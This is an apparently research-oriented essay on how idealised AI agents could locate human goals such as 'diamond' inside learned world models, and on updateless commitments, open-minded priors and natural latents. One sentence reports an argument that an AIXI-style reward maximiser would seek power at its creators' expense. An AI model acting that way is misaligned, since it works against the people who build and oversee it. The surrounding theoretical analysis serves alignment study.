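Arbital calls the missing step "utility rebinding", which means working out what an old goal refers to in a new model, and reports no known candidate formula for it. Part of the difficulty is that new physics can raise questions that the old concept doesn't settle. An agent that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but he could write that definition only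 because he already knew about neutrons. Arbital compares the question with whether chimpanzees are people, which is partly a question about what we value.

The agent might ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem with "programmer" as with "diamond".

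One commenter on the page thinks the toy problem causes most of this trouble, and that nobody should write an ontology into an agent by hand. A realistic agent would learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions, and it could use the same method to learn what the word means under a new theory of physics. More likely still, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics.

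This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic as a model of how real systems would fail, since people kept the word "carbon" through the discovery of the nucleus without a crisis. But the objection replaces the hand-written rule with a method for learning how words correspond to an initially unknown world, and someone still has to specify that method. Arbital also suggests restricting hypotheses to a causal language so that the agent could look for the causes of pictures of diamonds, which is one of several methods for locating a concept. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

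### Finding the goal in a learned model

Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In his example, his dogs are out of sight but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is satisfied because his mental model contains happy dogs.

A model-based agent works in two steps. It first finds the single program q that best explains its history h, taking account of both fit and prior weight. It then averages the utility over the internal states z that the program might have gone through:

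u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over possible sequences of internal states z.

The designers have to write the goal before they know what q will be, so they write a specification, such as a description or a set of images. The agent then looks for a matching structure in whatever model it learns.

Hibbard illustrates this with an environment that has three on-off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is on if exactly one of r and v was on, except that 1% of the time the result is flipped. The agent observes s and v. It can also overwrite both readings, which gives it a delusion box. Its goal is to make a switch match "the environment variable that is not observed".

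Apart from rare exceptions, the readings repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent infers a third variable. The specification matches that variable, and the agent sets its switch by its best estimate of r. It leaves the delusion box alone because overwriting its readings would make that estimate worse. Each step it failed to observe would bring another 1% chance that the cycle had changed course.

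The example does show that an agent can have a goal about something it never observes. The incentive to keep observing is less general, since Hibbard accepts that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would not need to observe any further.

Recognition is easy in this example because the designers know that the agent will learn a model made of on-off variables, exactly one of which is unobserved. For a goal such as "John Smith is healthy", the agent would have to recognise John Smith and his health in a model of unknown form. Hibbard assumes that the agent includes an algorithm for this but does not describe one. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning to look for a match. Hibbard also says that a model-based utility is impossible when the designers know nothing about the environment, and someone faced with an arbitrary program from the mixture is in that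 position.

A wrong match may be worse than none, because the agent will act on it confidently. Using a single model can also hide the problem. If A and B were the candidates in the two-readings example, Hibbard's agent would keep only A, where action 2 makes no diamonds, so it would take action 1 on both readings. Its choice would no longer depend on the reading, but on the second reading it would get an expected 1.2 diamonds instead of 4.8.

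### Valuing events instead of worlds

Abram Demski thinks the diamond problem starts from a mistaken view of utility, which he calls "reductive utility" and criticises in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020). On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration, and an agent's utility is a computable function of such worlds. If the world is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a procedure for detecting beauty in quarks.

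Demski prefers a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns both probability and value to events it can think about. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. There need not be any complete worlds, since it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail.

The values only have to be consistent with one another. If X and Y cannot both happen, the value of "X or Y" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a ring may have a diamond (probability 0.3, value 10) or a piece of glass (probability 0.1, value 2). Then "diamond or glass" is worth (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 8. The agent can work this out without knowing what a carbon atom is. When it learns about nuclei, it can add events about them without changing the event "the ring has a diamond".

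This avoids AIXI-atomic's failure, because the goal no longer depends on a particular theory of physics. But it assumes recognition from the start, since an agent can value only what it can already think about. Even if the agent can think about the events "A is right" and "there are many diamonds", it still needs to know how many diamonds to expect if A is right and it takes action 1. The two readings give different answers, ten and two.

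A critical review on the same page makes a similar complaint. The reviewer agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks the framework "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their values. Demski's position relies on logical induction. As Garrabrant and colleagues present it, the logical induction algorithm never uses the interpretation of its sentences. The reviewer adds that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the ontology problem while keeping utility functions, although it has its own drawbacks.

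Demski also wants to allow utilities that no program can compute. Suppose an agent's utility is 10 if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the agent's history day by day can never establish that the button will stay unpressed. Demski's agent only needs a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it updates as the days pass.

The reviewer replies that even this probability can be uncomputable. Suppose the button is pressed on day n if a randomly chosen program halts after n steps. Anyone can calculate what happens on a given day, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's Ω. An agent can therefore understand an event fully and still be unable to compute its value.

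### Utilities over histories

The most direct generalisation of AIXI replaces the sum of rewards with some other function of the agent's history (everything it has done and observed). In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) want a wider choice of goals partly for safety. They say AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form the rewards took.

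They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. Continuous roughly means that a long enough piece of the history determines the utility to any accuracy you want. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, you should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

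Some programs in the mixture print a finite history and then nothing more, so the agent also needs a utility for histories that stop. One interpretation is that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural that the program has stopped making predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant of what comes next. They then consider a cautious agent that assumes the worst continuation.

How an agent interprets the program stopping can change which action it chooses. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of one half that the program stops instead. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If stopping means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, since this environment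 has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it becomes the better policy. As with the diamonds, the program and its output are the same under both interpretations.

Histories contain only actions and observations, so this kind of agent does not need to recognise anything in its hypotheses. That difficulty is left to whoever writes the utility function. Hibbard's u(h) is also formally a function of the history, so Wyeth and Hutter's agent could use it if it were continuous. Finding diamonds would then be entirely part of calculating u. The two readings of program A would give two different functions, and the agent would maximise whichever one it had. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says that he does not think it is easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, and that the paper does not address that problem directly.

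## Should an uninterpreted hypothesis count when an agent makes commitments?

An agent can often recover from a poor prior by waiting for evidence, but not if it commits itself before the evidence arrives. The weight it gives an opaque hypothesis when it commits can therefore affect everything it does afterwards.

Some decision theorists think an agent should always act as if it had made the best possible commitments in advance. Their standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and Omega asks for the $100. Paying now can only lose you money, so most agents would refuse. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from its prior, whatever it has since observed. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected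 value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes a version in which Omega comes back every week to ask again because of the same toss, and the updateless agent pays every time.

Such an agent can still learn. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to new information the way your past self would have wanted. The agent uses an observation to determine which part of its plan to carry out, but doesn't change the probabilities by which it judges the plan, so faults in those probabilities matter more than usual. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that updatelessness is likely to amplify any problem with the prior, and that it is unclear which priors would be safe.

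Agents may also have a reason to commit before they have thought much. Kokotajlo (*The "Commitment Races" problem*, 2019) points out that agents who care only about consequences want to commit as soon as possible, because a known commitment changes what others do. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (*Open-minded updatelessness*) worry that early AI systems might commit in this way before they have conceived of some important possibilities.

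### Chicken against a predictor

In this version of Chicken, Alice plays against a predictor, and each can swerve or dare. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. The predictor moves first and Alice sees its move, but it knows in advance how she would respond to either move.

Alice has two policies worth considering. She can always dare, or she can give way, which means swerving if the predictor dares and daring otherwise. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will always dare, so she gets 0. If it foresees that she will give way, it dares, and she gets −1. An agent that judges each move by its consequences from then on will give way, because once the predictor has dared, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring.

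There may also be crazy predictors, who dare whatever Alice's policy is. They need not be irrational. In a more realistic negotiation, the other side might have committed itself to a principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of. If p is Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy, her policies are worth

always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

give way: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1.

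The two are equal at p = 1/10. Below that, an updateless Alice always dares, even against a crazy predictor. When she sees the predictor dare, she can work out that it is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She dares anyway and gets −10, because the policy looked better before she knew which kind of predictor she would meet.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

Now suppose the idea of a crazy predictor has never occurred to Alice. She plans to always dare and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares, and she thinks of the possibility for the first time.

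If the agent is closed-minded, she ignores what she has newly become aware of and keeps to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had at the start, given everything she is now aware of. She then follows the policy that is best on that prior among those consistent with what she has already done.

This differs from Bayesian updating because the predictor's move only makes Alice think of the possibility that this predictor is crazy. She does not treat the move as evidence for that possibility, and she then judges her policies as if the game had not yet begun.

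Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose the new prior. In their simplest example, which they call unrealistic, she divides the probability equally. With 1/2 on a crazy predictor, always daring is worth −5, so she gives way. They find it slightly more realistic for her to consider how evolution might have shaped her possible opponents. If that led her to put less than 1/10 on a crazy predictor, she would go on daring, so being open-minded does not always mean giving way.

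Closed-mindedness is simple, but it sometimes doesn't determine what to do, as when someone discovers a rule that forbids the move they had planned. Macé and colleagues think this problem is easy to fix, for example by choosing the permitted policy closest to the original plan. They object mainly that a closed-minded agent keeps acting on a prior that left out something important.

### A crazy predictor without a label

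Macé and colleagues do not consider a universal mixture, but it is possible to extend their game to one. Each hypothesis is now a program that takes Alice's policy as input and prints the predictor's move and her payoff. (AIXI's programs receive actions one at a time, so they could not respond to what Alice would do later.)

Suppose a ten-bit program prints "dare" for every policy. It has a weight of 1/1024, and for simplicity the rest of the weight goes to programs that behave like normal predictors. Alice can run the ten-bit program, but she does not recognise that it describes a driver who never gives way. Always daring has an expected value of −10/1024, or about −0.01, so she plans to dare. The predictor then dares, and somebody explains to her what the program describes.

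If giving the program weight already made Alice aware of the possibility, the explanation adds no new one, so she keeps her prior and dares. If she became aware of it only when she understood the program, her awareness has grown. Because she is open-minded, she then sets a new prior, and if that prior is 1/2, she gives way.

| Prior probability of a crazy predictor | Always dare | Give way | Better policy |
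|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | −0.01 | −1 | Always dare |
| 1/10 | −1 | −1 | Equal |
| 0.2 | −2 | −1 | Give way |
| 1/2 | −5 | −1 | Give way |

Each prior makes the action that the other favours look like a mistake. Continuing to dare loses Alice 4 points on average under the new prior, while giving way loses her 0.99 under the old one. Running the program again cannot settle which prior to use, because it prints the same moves as before.

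An agent can be cautious without recognising what a hypothesis means, as the row for 0.2 shows. If the program has a weight of 0.2, always daring is worth −2, and an ideal updateless agent gives way. To do this, it needs to know only the printed moves and payoffs, not what the program is about.

The program could reach this weight through ordinary learning. Suppose it correctly predicted eight bits before the game, while every other program treated them as fair coin tosses. Its odds would rise from 1 : 1,023 to 256 : 1,023, a weight of 0.2. If Alice became updateless at the start of the game, she would use that weight and give way. If she judged policies from before her first observation, she would still use 1/1024 and dare. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back to go.

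Leaving opaque hypotheses out of commitments altogether would therefore be a mistake. An agent that gave the program a weight of 0.2 but ignored it would expect 0 from always daring, although its own mixture implies an expected payoff of −2. It is harder to say whether the weight should change once the agent understands the program.

### Two ways to revise a prior

Jesse Clifton, one of the three authors, later explained that open-mindedness was meant to let an agent revise its prior in two ways. The agent may become aware of new possibilities, which changes the prior's support (the set of hypotheses with positive weight), or it may do some philosophy and find better principles for setting priors.

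A universal prior gives every computable hypothesis positive weight from the start, so explaining a program to the agent cannot add that program to the prior's support. Something uncomputable, such as the aliens' halting box, could still be new, but a driver who always dares is computable and so already in the support. If a new possibility has to be an addition to the support, only philosophy can give an agent with a universal prior a reason to revise it for computable worlds. Awareness growth can give it another reason only if being aware of a hypothesis requires more than giving it positive weight.

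Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that ratios between old credences should not change. Its implications here depend on whether Alice was already aware of the program. If she was, the ratio of 1 : 1,023 must stay the same, so she cannot move to 1/2 under the rule. If she has only just become aware of it, the rule doesn't restrict how much weight she gives it. Macé and colleagues discuss the rule but, like Mahtani, do not accept it in general.

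Alice also needs a reason to think that 1/1024 was too low. She already knew how the program would respond to each of her policies. Learning that other programs describe crazy predictors would not give her a reason either, because an ideal agent has already added up the weights of all programs that print the same moves. An agent with limited computing power might have missed some of these programs, but finding them would be a logical update.

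A better reason would come from a principle that depends on what a hypothesis is about. Alice can't set a prior by thinking about how opponents evolve unless she knows that the program describes an opponent. Clifton doubts that we should spread probability evenly over programs, because the result depends on the programming language, and would rather spread it evenly over whatever is basic in our explanations, perhaps position and momentum in Newtonian mechanics. Nobody can apply a principle like that to a program they can't interpret.

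Revising a prior through philosophy may therefore also require recognising what the hypothesis means. Alice might have held the right principle all along but been unable to apply it to this program. Once she understands the program, she can apply the principle, and the weight she gives the program could then rise, fall or stay the same. She can make this revision even if we say she was aware of the possibility from the beginning.

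An agent that sets prior weights only by program length would reject all this, because it gives a ten-bit program a weight of 1/1024 whatever the program describes. But program length depends on the choice of universal machine. If another machine encodes the same program in three bits, its weight is 1/8, always daring is worth −1.25, and Alice should give way. With four bits, the weight is 1/16, always daring is worth about −0.63, and she should dare.

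Neth discusses how different universal priors converge, but this convergence helps only an agent that uses its latest probabilities. An updateless agent keeps judging policies by its prior, so the convergence doesn't affect its decisions. It needs a defence of the prior itself, and "this program is short on my machine" is a weak one when one bit of program length can change the agent's choice. Recognising what a hypothesis means may help the agent find a better defence, but it doesn't automatically justify doubling or halving the hypothesis's weight.

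### Taking advantage of recognition

A normal predictor may be able to profit from Alice's open-mindedness. If it foresees that she will think of crazy predictors when it dares, and will then give way, it will dare. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by sticking to her plan. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by expanding the agent's awareness and the agent then does worse against that adversary than under its earlier policy.

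Alice could protect herself by refusing to revise her plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable. In this game she would then always dare, which has an expected value of −5 under a prior of 1/2. Macé and colleagues show that when an agent's awareness grows, no rule can in general both avoid exploitation and choose the policy that is best under the revised prior. They prefer the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

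Clifton defends this choice by comparing Alice with someone who was fully aware from the start. With a prior of 1/2, that person would also have given way, and normal predictors would have exploited that. On this view, open-mindedness gives others a reason to tell Alice only about things she would have wanted to know before the game.

This is convincing when Alice becomes fully aware, but an adversary might explain only some of her hypotheses. Her mixture could also include a vindictive predictor, which swerves if she would always dare but rams her if she would give way, even after she has swerved. In this example, being rammed is worth −10 to her, and she divides her prior equally among the kinds of predictor she recognises. If she recognises only normal and crazy predictors, always daring is worth −5 and giving way −1, so she gives way. If she recognises all three, always daring is worth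 −10/3 (about −3.3) and giving way is worth (−1 − 1 − 10)/3 = −4, so she should dare.

A normal predictor would explain the crazy program to Alice and not mention the vindictive one. Part of the problem is her crude rule of dividing probability equally, which makes a possibility likely as soon as she recognises it. A rule based on how common such opponents are would be harder to manipulate, but it would still leave out any type that nobody had explained to her. Program-length weights avoid this problem because they include all three types from the start.

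Macé and colleagues leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so to save computing time, or because it expects to acquire beliefs it does not now endorse. It might also find that others respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because such a policy is easier to simulate.

### Does the commitment race start again?

Kokotajlo thinks the commitment race comes back as a race to shape what other agents are aware of. If others revise their priors whenever they meet a strategy they had not imagined, you can gain by committing to an outrageous one. Once they learn of your threat, they will give it substantial prior weight and conclude that they should have planned to yield all along.

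Clifton replies that open-mindedness removes a reason not to think. Agents in a race may be afraid to think further, because what they learn could weaken their position, so they commit on the basis of poor priors. An open-minded agent can keep thinking, because it wants the policy its fully aware self would have chosen. This answers the worry about careless commitments better than the worry about threats, since someone could still alter what the agent becomes aware of.

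Kokotajlo grants that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. If an agent's prior already covers your strategy, adopting that strategy does not make the agent revise the prior. A universal prior covers every computable strategy, so if weight counts as awareness, nobody can use an outrageous commitment to expand the prior. This is an advantage of counting uninterpreted hypotheses as possibilities the agent is already aware of. The disadvantage is that Alice has to keep the weight of 1/1024 even if she comes to think it absurd. If she may still revise it on philosophical grounds, her opponents have an incentive to give her philosophical arguments for doing so.

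Soto describes a more general trade-off. The more an agent's actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to its situation, but the more others can exploit it. No way of balancing the two works for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies. For example, two universal agents might each give a probability below 1/10 to meeting an opponent who always dares. Both would then commit to always daring, and both would get −10. Better computers would not prevent this if the agents' priors were the cause.

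*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. The author then reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

Clifton adds that open-mindedness need not be permanent. If an agent knows of specific opponents who would punish it for staying open-minded, and gives them enough weight, it can conclude from its own calculation that it should stop. If it knows of none, Clifton thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does harm. An agent with a universal mixture does not fit neatly into either case, because it gives weight to programs that behave like such opponents but may not recognise any of them. It can include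 their effects in its calculation without being able to give any reason for its choice.

### Setting weight aside for the unimagined

Alice might avoid some bad commitments by giving weight to a catch-all hypothesis that the predictor is of a kind she has not thought of. Suppose she gives it 30% and guesses that half of these unknown predictors would crash into someone who always dares, and the rest would swerve. Always daring is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × (−10) = −1.5. If she expects to lose at most 1 by giving way, whatever the predictor is like, she gives way before she has thought of a crazy predictor.

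The catch-all makes her more cautious, but it doesn't settle how much probability she should give crazy predictors when she later thinks of them specifically. She might keep her old prior, which gives them the 15% implied by her guess, or revise it because she decides she should have given them 2%. At 2%, with no other danger left in the catch-all, always daring would be worth −0.2, and she should dare after all.

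For an ideal agent with a universal mixture, the opaque programs together serve as a catch-all. This catch-all is far more informative than Alice's because the agent can run each program and add up the results, rather than guess that half of them would crash. But each program's prior weight still comes from its length, and the agent cannot ask whether a program describes a sensible possibility until it can interpret it.

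### Lizard worlds

An opaque hypothesis can also be dangerous because it has too much weight. Demski illustrates this with Lizard World, whose inhabitants admire ordinary agents, who update on what they see, and richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like one. Suppose your prior gives a 50% chance to living there and 50% to living on Earth, and Omega offers you the counterfactual mugging on Earth. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards offer more than that for a policy of refusing, an updateless agent refuses.

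If the prior gives Lizard World a weight of 1/1024 and Earth the rest, the lizards would have to offer more than 1,023 × $4,950, or about $5.1 million, for the agent to obey them. A program can describe a reward of that size in a few bits. Even if the agent is certain that it lives on Earth and has never seen a lizard, it still judges the policy by the prior. Demski worries that a prior as broad as Solomonoff's contains many such worlds, and that an updateless agent would follow orders from imaginary lizards instead of learning.

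If the lizard program is opaque, the agent will not know why it is refusing Omega's offer. The agent can check that the program has influence, but the crazy predictor's program could pass the same check, so the check would not show which of the two deserved to be taken seriously.

Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too. One might believe that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai said that a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, and that working out what priors should contain is a task for philosophy. Demski answered that an agent that updates is also protected by evidence, which can count against the god, and by teachers, who can correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. Neither protection reduces Lizard World's influence on an updateless agent, because that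 influence depends only on the hypothesis's prior weight.

Opposing lizards might also cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusing there may be another that rewards paying. Demski conceded that the original claim was too strong but doubts that everything cancels. If two opposing worlds offer equal rewards but one has a program one bit longer, half the influence of the world with the shorter program remains. With a universal prior, the remainder depends on the choice of machine.

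One possible remedy is to let the agent update after a delay. At each time, it would act as an updateless agent whose prior includes everything it had observed up to some earlier time, and that earlier time would keep moving forward. The agent would eventually disregard the lizards and stop paying the Omega who returns every week. Demski does not endorse this as a rule of rationality. One objection is that an agent that expects to update later has an incentive to change itself so that it won't.

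The hypotheses could also bargain with one another. In Demski's example, you have $500 and Omega will make the same offer five times on a single toss. You maximise the product of your final wealth on heads and on tails, rather than your expected money. Agreeing twice gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million. Agreeing three times gives $30,500 × $200, or 6.1 million, so you stop after two. A fair bargain might similarly limit how much Lizard World could demand from Earth, but nobody has worked out the details.

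Demski's broadest argument is that we do not yet know which prior we endorse. Suppose we are building an AI to act on the human prior, and we have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. We would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct rather than keep compromising between them because it started at 50/50. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since we are still working out what our own priors should be.

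This supports Clifton's second way of revising a prior, which can lower a weight as well as raise it. Someone who recognised Lizard World might decide that it deserved almost no weight and that the crazy predictor deserved more. A rule based on length must treat the two programs alike if they are equally long. To treat them differently, the agent needs either a test it can apply without interpreting them, such as a limit on what one hypothesis can demand from the others, or a way to find out what they describe.

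## How could a known concept be found inside an unfamiliar hypothesis?

Someone who wants to find a diamond or a guard inside a hypothesis needs a clue to search with. Researchers have tried using its behaviour, its effects, what separate observations reveal about it, and the computations it involves.

### Matching behaviour

A goal defined in terms of atoms, like AIXI-atomic's, may lose its definite meaning if the agent switches to a model in which atoms are not basic. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, and tries to resolve it by translating the states of the new model into states of the old one.

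The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes action x, the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a table Tˣ. A table A gives the probabilities of the agent's sensor readings in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

A translation φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. A second translation, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. A computer searches for the φ and ψ that minimise

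Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ), with both sums over all actions x.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting with the table on the right when the one on the left is correct. D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) is small if we can predict the new model by translating its state into the old model, running the old model for one step and translating back. D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is small if the translated states give the right sensor readings. The rest of the formula tests the old model's predictions in the same way.

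In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
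|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old right end had a utility of 1 and the other cells had 0. After translation, the new right end has 1 and the others 0, so the agent goes where most people would expect.

The middle cell is harder to interpret. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the agent would now value new cell 4 at 1 and the middle cell at about 0.5. That 0.5 comes from how well the two models fit, not from anyone's decision that standing in the middle is half as good. The fit is also imperfect. One step right from the middle never reaches the end of the new corridor, but the translated old model gives it about a one-half chance of doing so.

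De Blanc assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, and this links the two models. Without the labels "left" and "right", the mirror image of the corridor would fit equally well, and the agent might go to the wrong end.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. A model with 100 on-off variables has 2^100 states, so a translation between two such models would need about 10^60 entries. The search also always returns its best match, even when that match is poor, and a faster computer would not fix this problem.

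### Hypotheses in a readable format

Another proposal is to restrict the prior to hypotheses written in a format that people know how to search, such as a dynamic Bayesian network. A dynamic Bayesian network is a list of variables, such as "the lamp is on", with a rule for each variable that gives the probabilities of its next value from the current values of certain others. Unlike an arbitrary program, the network lists what each variable depends on, so one can find the causes of a picture of a diamond by starting at the camera's pixels and following the rules backwards.

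The restriction need not exclude any computable sequence, because one can build a computer out of these variables. Each bit of memory becomes a variable whose next value depends on a few other bits and on the current instruction. A network with enough variables can imitate any computer with a limited memory, and a language that also describes networks of unlimited size can imitate a universal machine. Every computable sequence then has a network that produces it, and a prior that favours short descriptions gives that network positive weight. The restriction also does little harm to prediction because, as Neth notes, different universal priors converge as data accumulate.

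Unfortunately, the network that imitates a computer also makes unreadable programs possible hypotheses again. Suppose a 3,000-bit program predicts the observations and a network that can run it takes 1,000 bits to describe, so the imitation takes 4,000 bits in total. If the shortest network with a separate variable for diamonds takes 5,000 bits, that network starts with 2^(−1000) times the weight of the imitation. No data will change that ratio if both make the same predictions. Anyone who traces the causes of a picture back through the imitation will find bits of computer memory. AIXI-atomic had the same problem with a computer made of atoms.

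A readable prior therefore helps only if describing the world directly takes fewer bits than imitating a program that describes it. This is a reason to want a richer language with objects, categories and several levels of detail. People can think about an aeroplane's wings without listing their atoms, and a good language might let a hypothesis describe wings that way too. "Diamond" might then be one of its categories. The agent would have to search for the concept again whenever its model changed. This could happen long before it discovered any new physics, for example if it found a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds.

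Even if the network were perfectly readable, a picture of a diamond would have many causes, including the diamond, the lamp, the camera and the person who set up the photograph. A description of how carbon atoms bond could narrow the list. If several candidates remained and they favoured different actions, asking its programmers would be safer for the agent than averaging over the candidates.

### What does a concept point to?

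A search also needs a standard for success. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this standard is hard to state because people mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that the friend is happy but never find out. They care about the friend's actual happiness, not their own estimate of it. Yet "the friend's happiness" is a variable in their model of the world, and that model may be wrong. For example, if someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do.

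An AI that tries to help a person may therefore predict badly if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not contain the variables that the person cares about.

Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows somebody pictures from different possible worlds. Some of those worlds have a genocide under way, but few of the pictures show it, so the person usually doesn't notice. They give low rankings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

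Wentworth wants a method for determining whether a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world and, if so, to what. The concept of a ghost probably corresponds to nothing. The concept of a tree is more likely to correspond to something, because an alien with a completely different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

### Natural latents

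*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a variable Λ that Bob's variables will determine, whichever ones he uses. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
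- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close. You can work out the temperature almost exactly from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Once you know it, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

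The theorem assumes that Bob's variables also satisfy mediation. If Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, Bob's variables determine it. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the values of Bob's variables, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Λ. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ has a single possible value once Bob's variables are known.

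Only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ cannot vary with X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob could equally well use X₂, so Alice's variable must also be recoverable from X₂ alone.

Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Alice picks one at random and flips it in two batches of equal size. Her variable Λ is which coin she picked. The batches are independent given the coin, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because a batch can be misleading. Its error is the average uncertainty about the coin, in bits, that remains after seeing one batch. The uncertainty is 1 bit before any flips. If one batch leaves ε bits, then by the theorem Bob's variables leave at most 2ε bits.

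| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty left by one batch | Limit on the uncertainty left by Bob's variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits | 0.009 bits |

The guarantee is almost useless when each batch is a single flip, but with nine flips in each batch, Bob's variables almost determine which coin it is, even if he has never thought of the flips as coming from one of two coins.

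In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails were in the majority, then does the same again. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

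However, the majority is not a natural latent. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that most flips were heads does not explain this. The bias does, and either batch gives a good estimate of it.

### How far the theorem reaches

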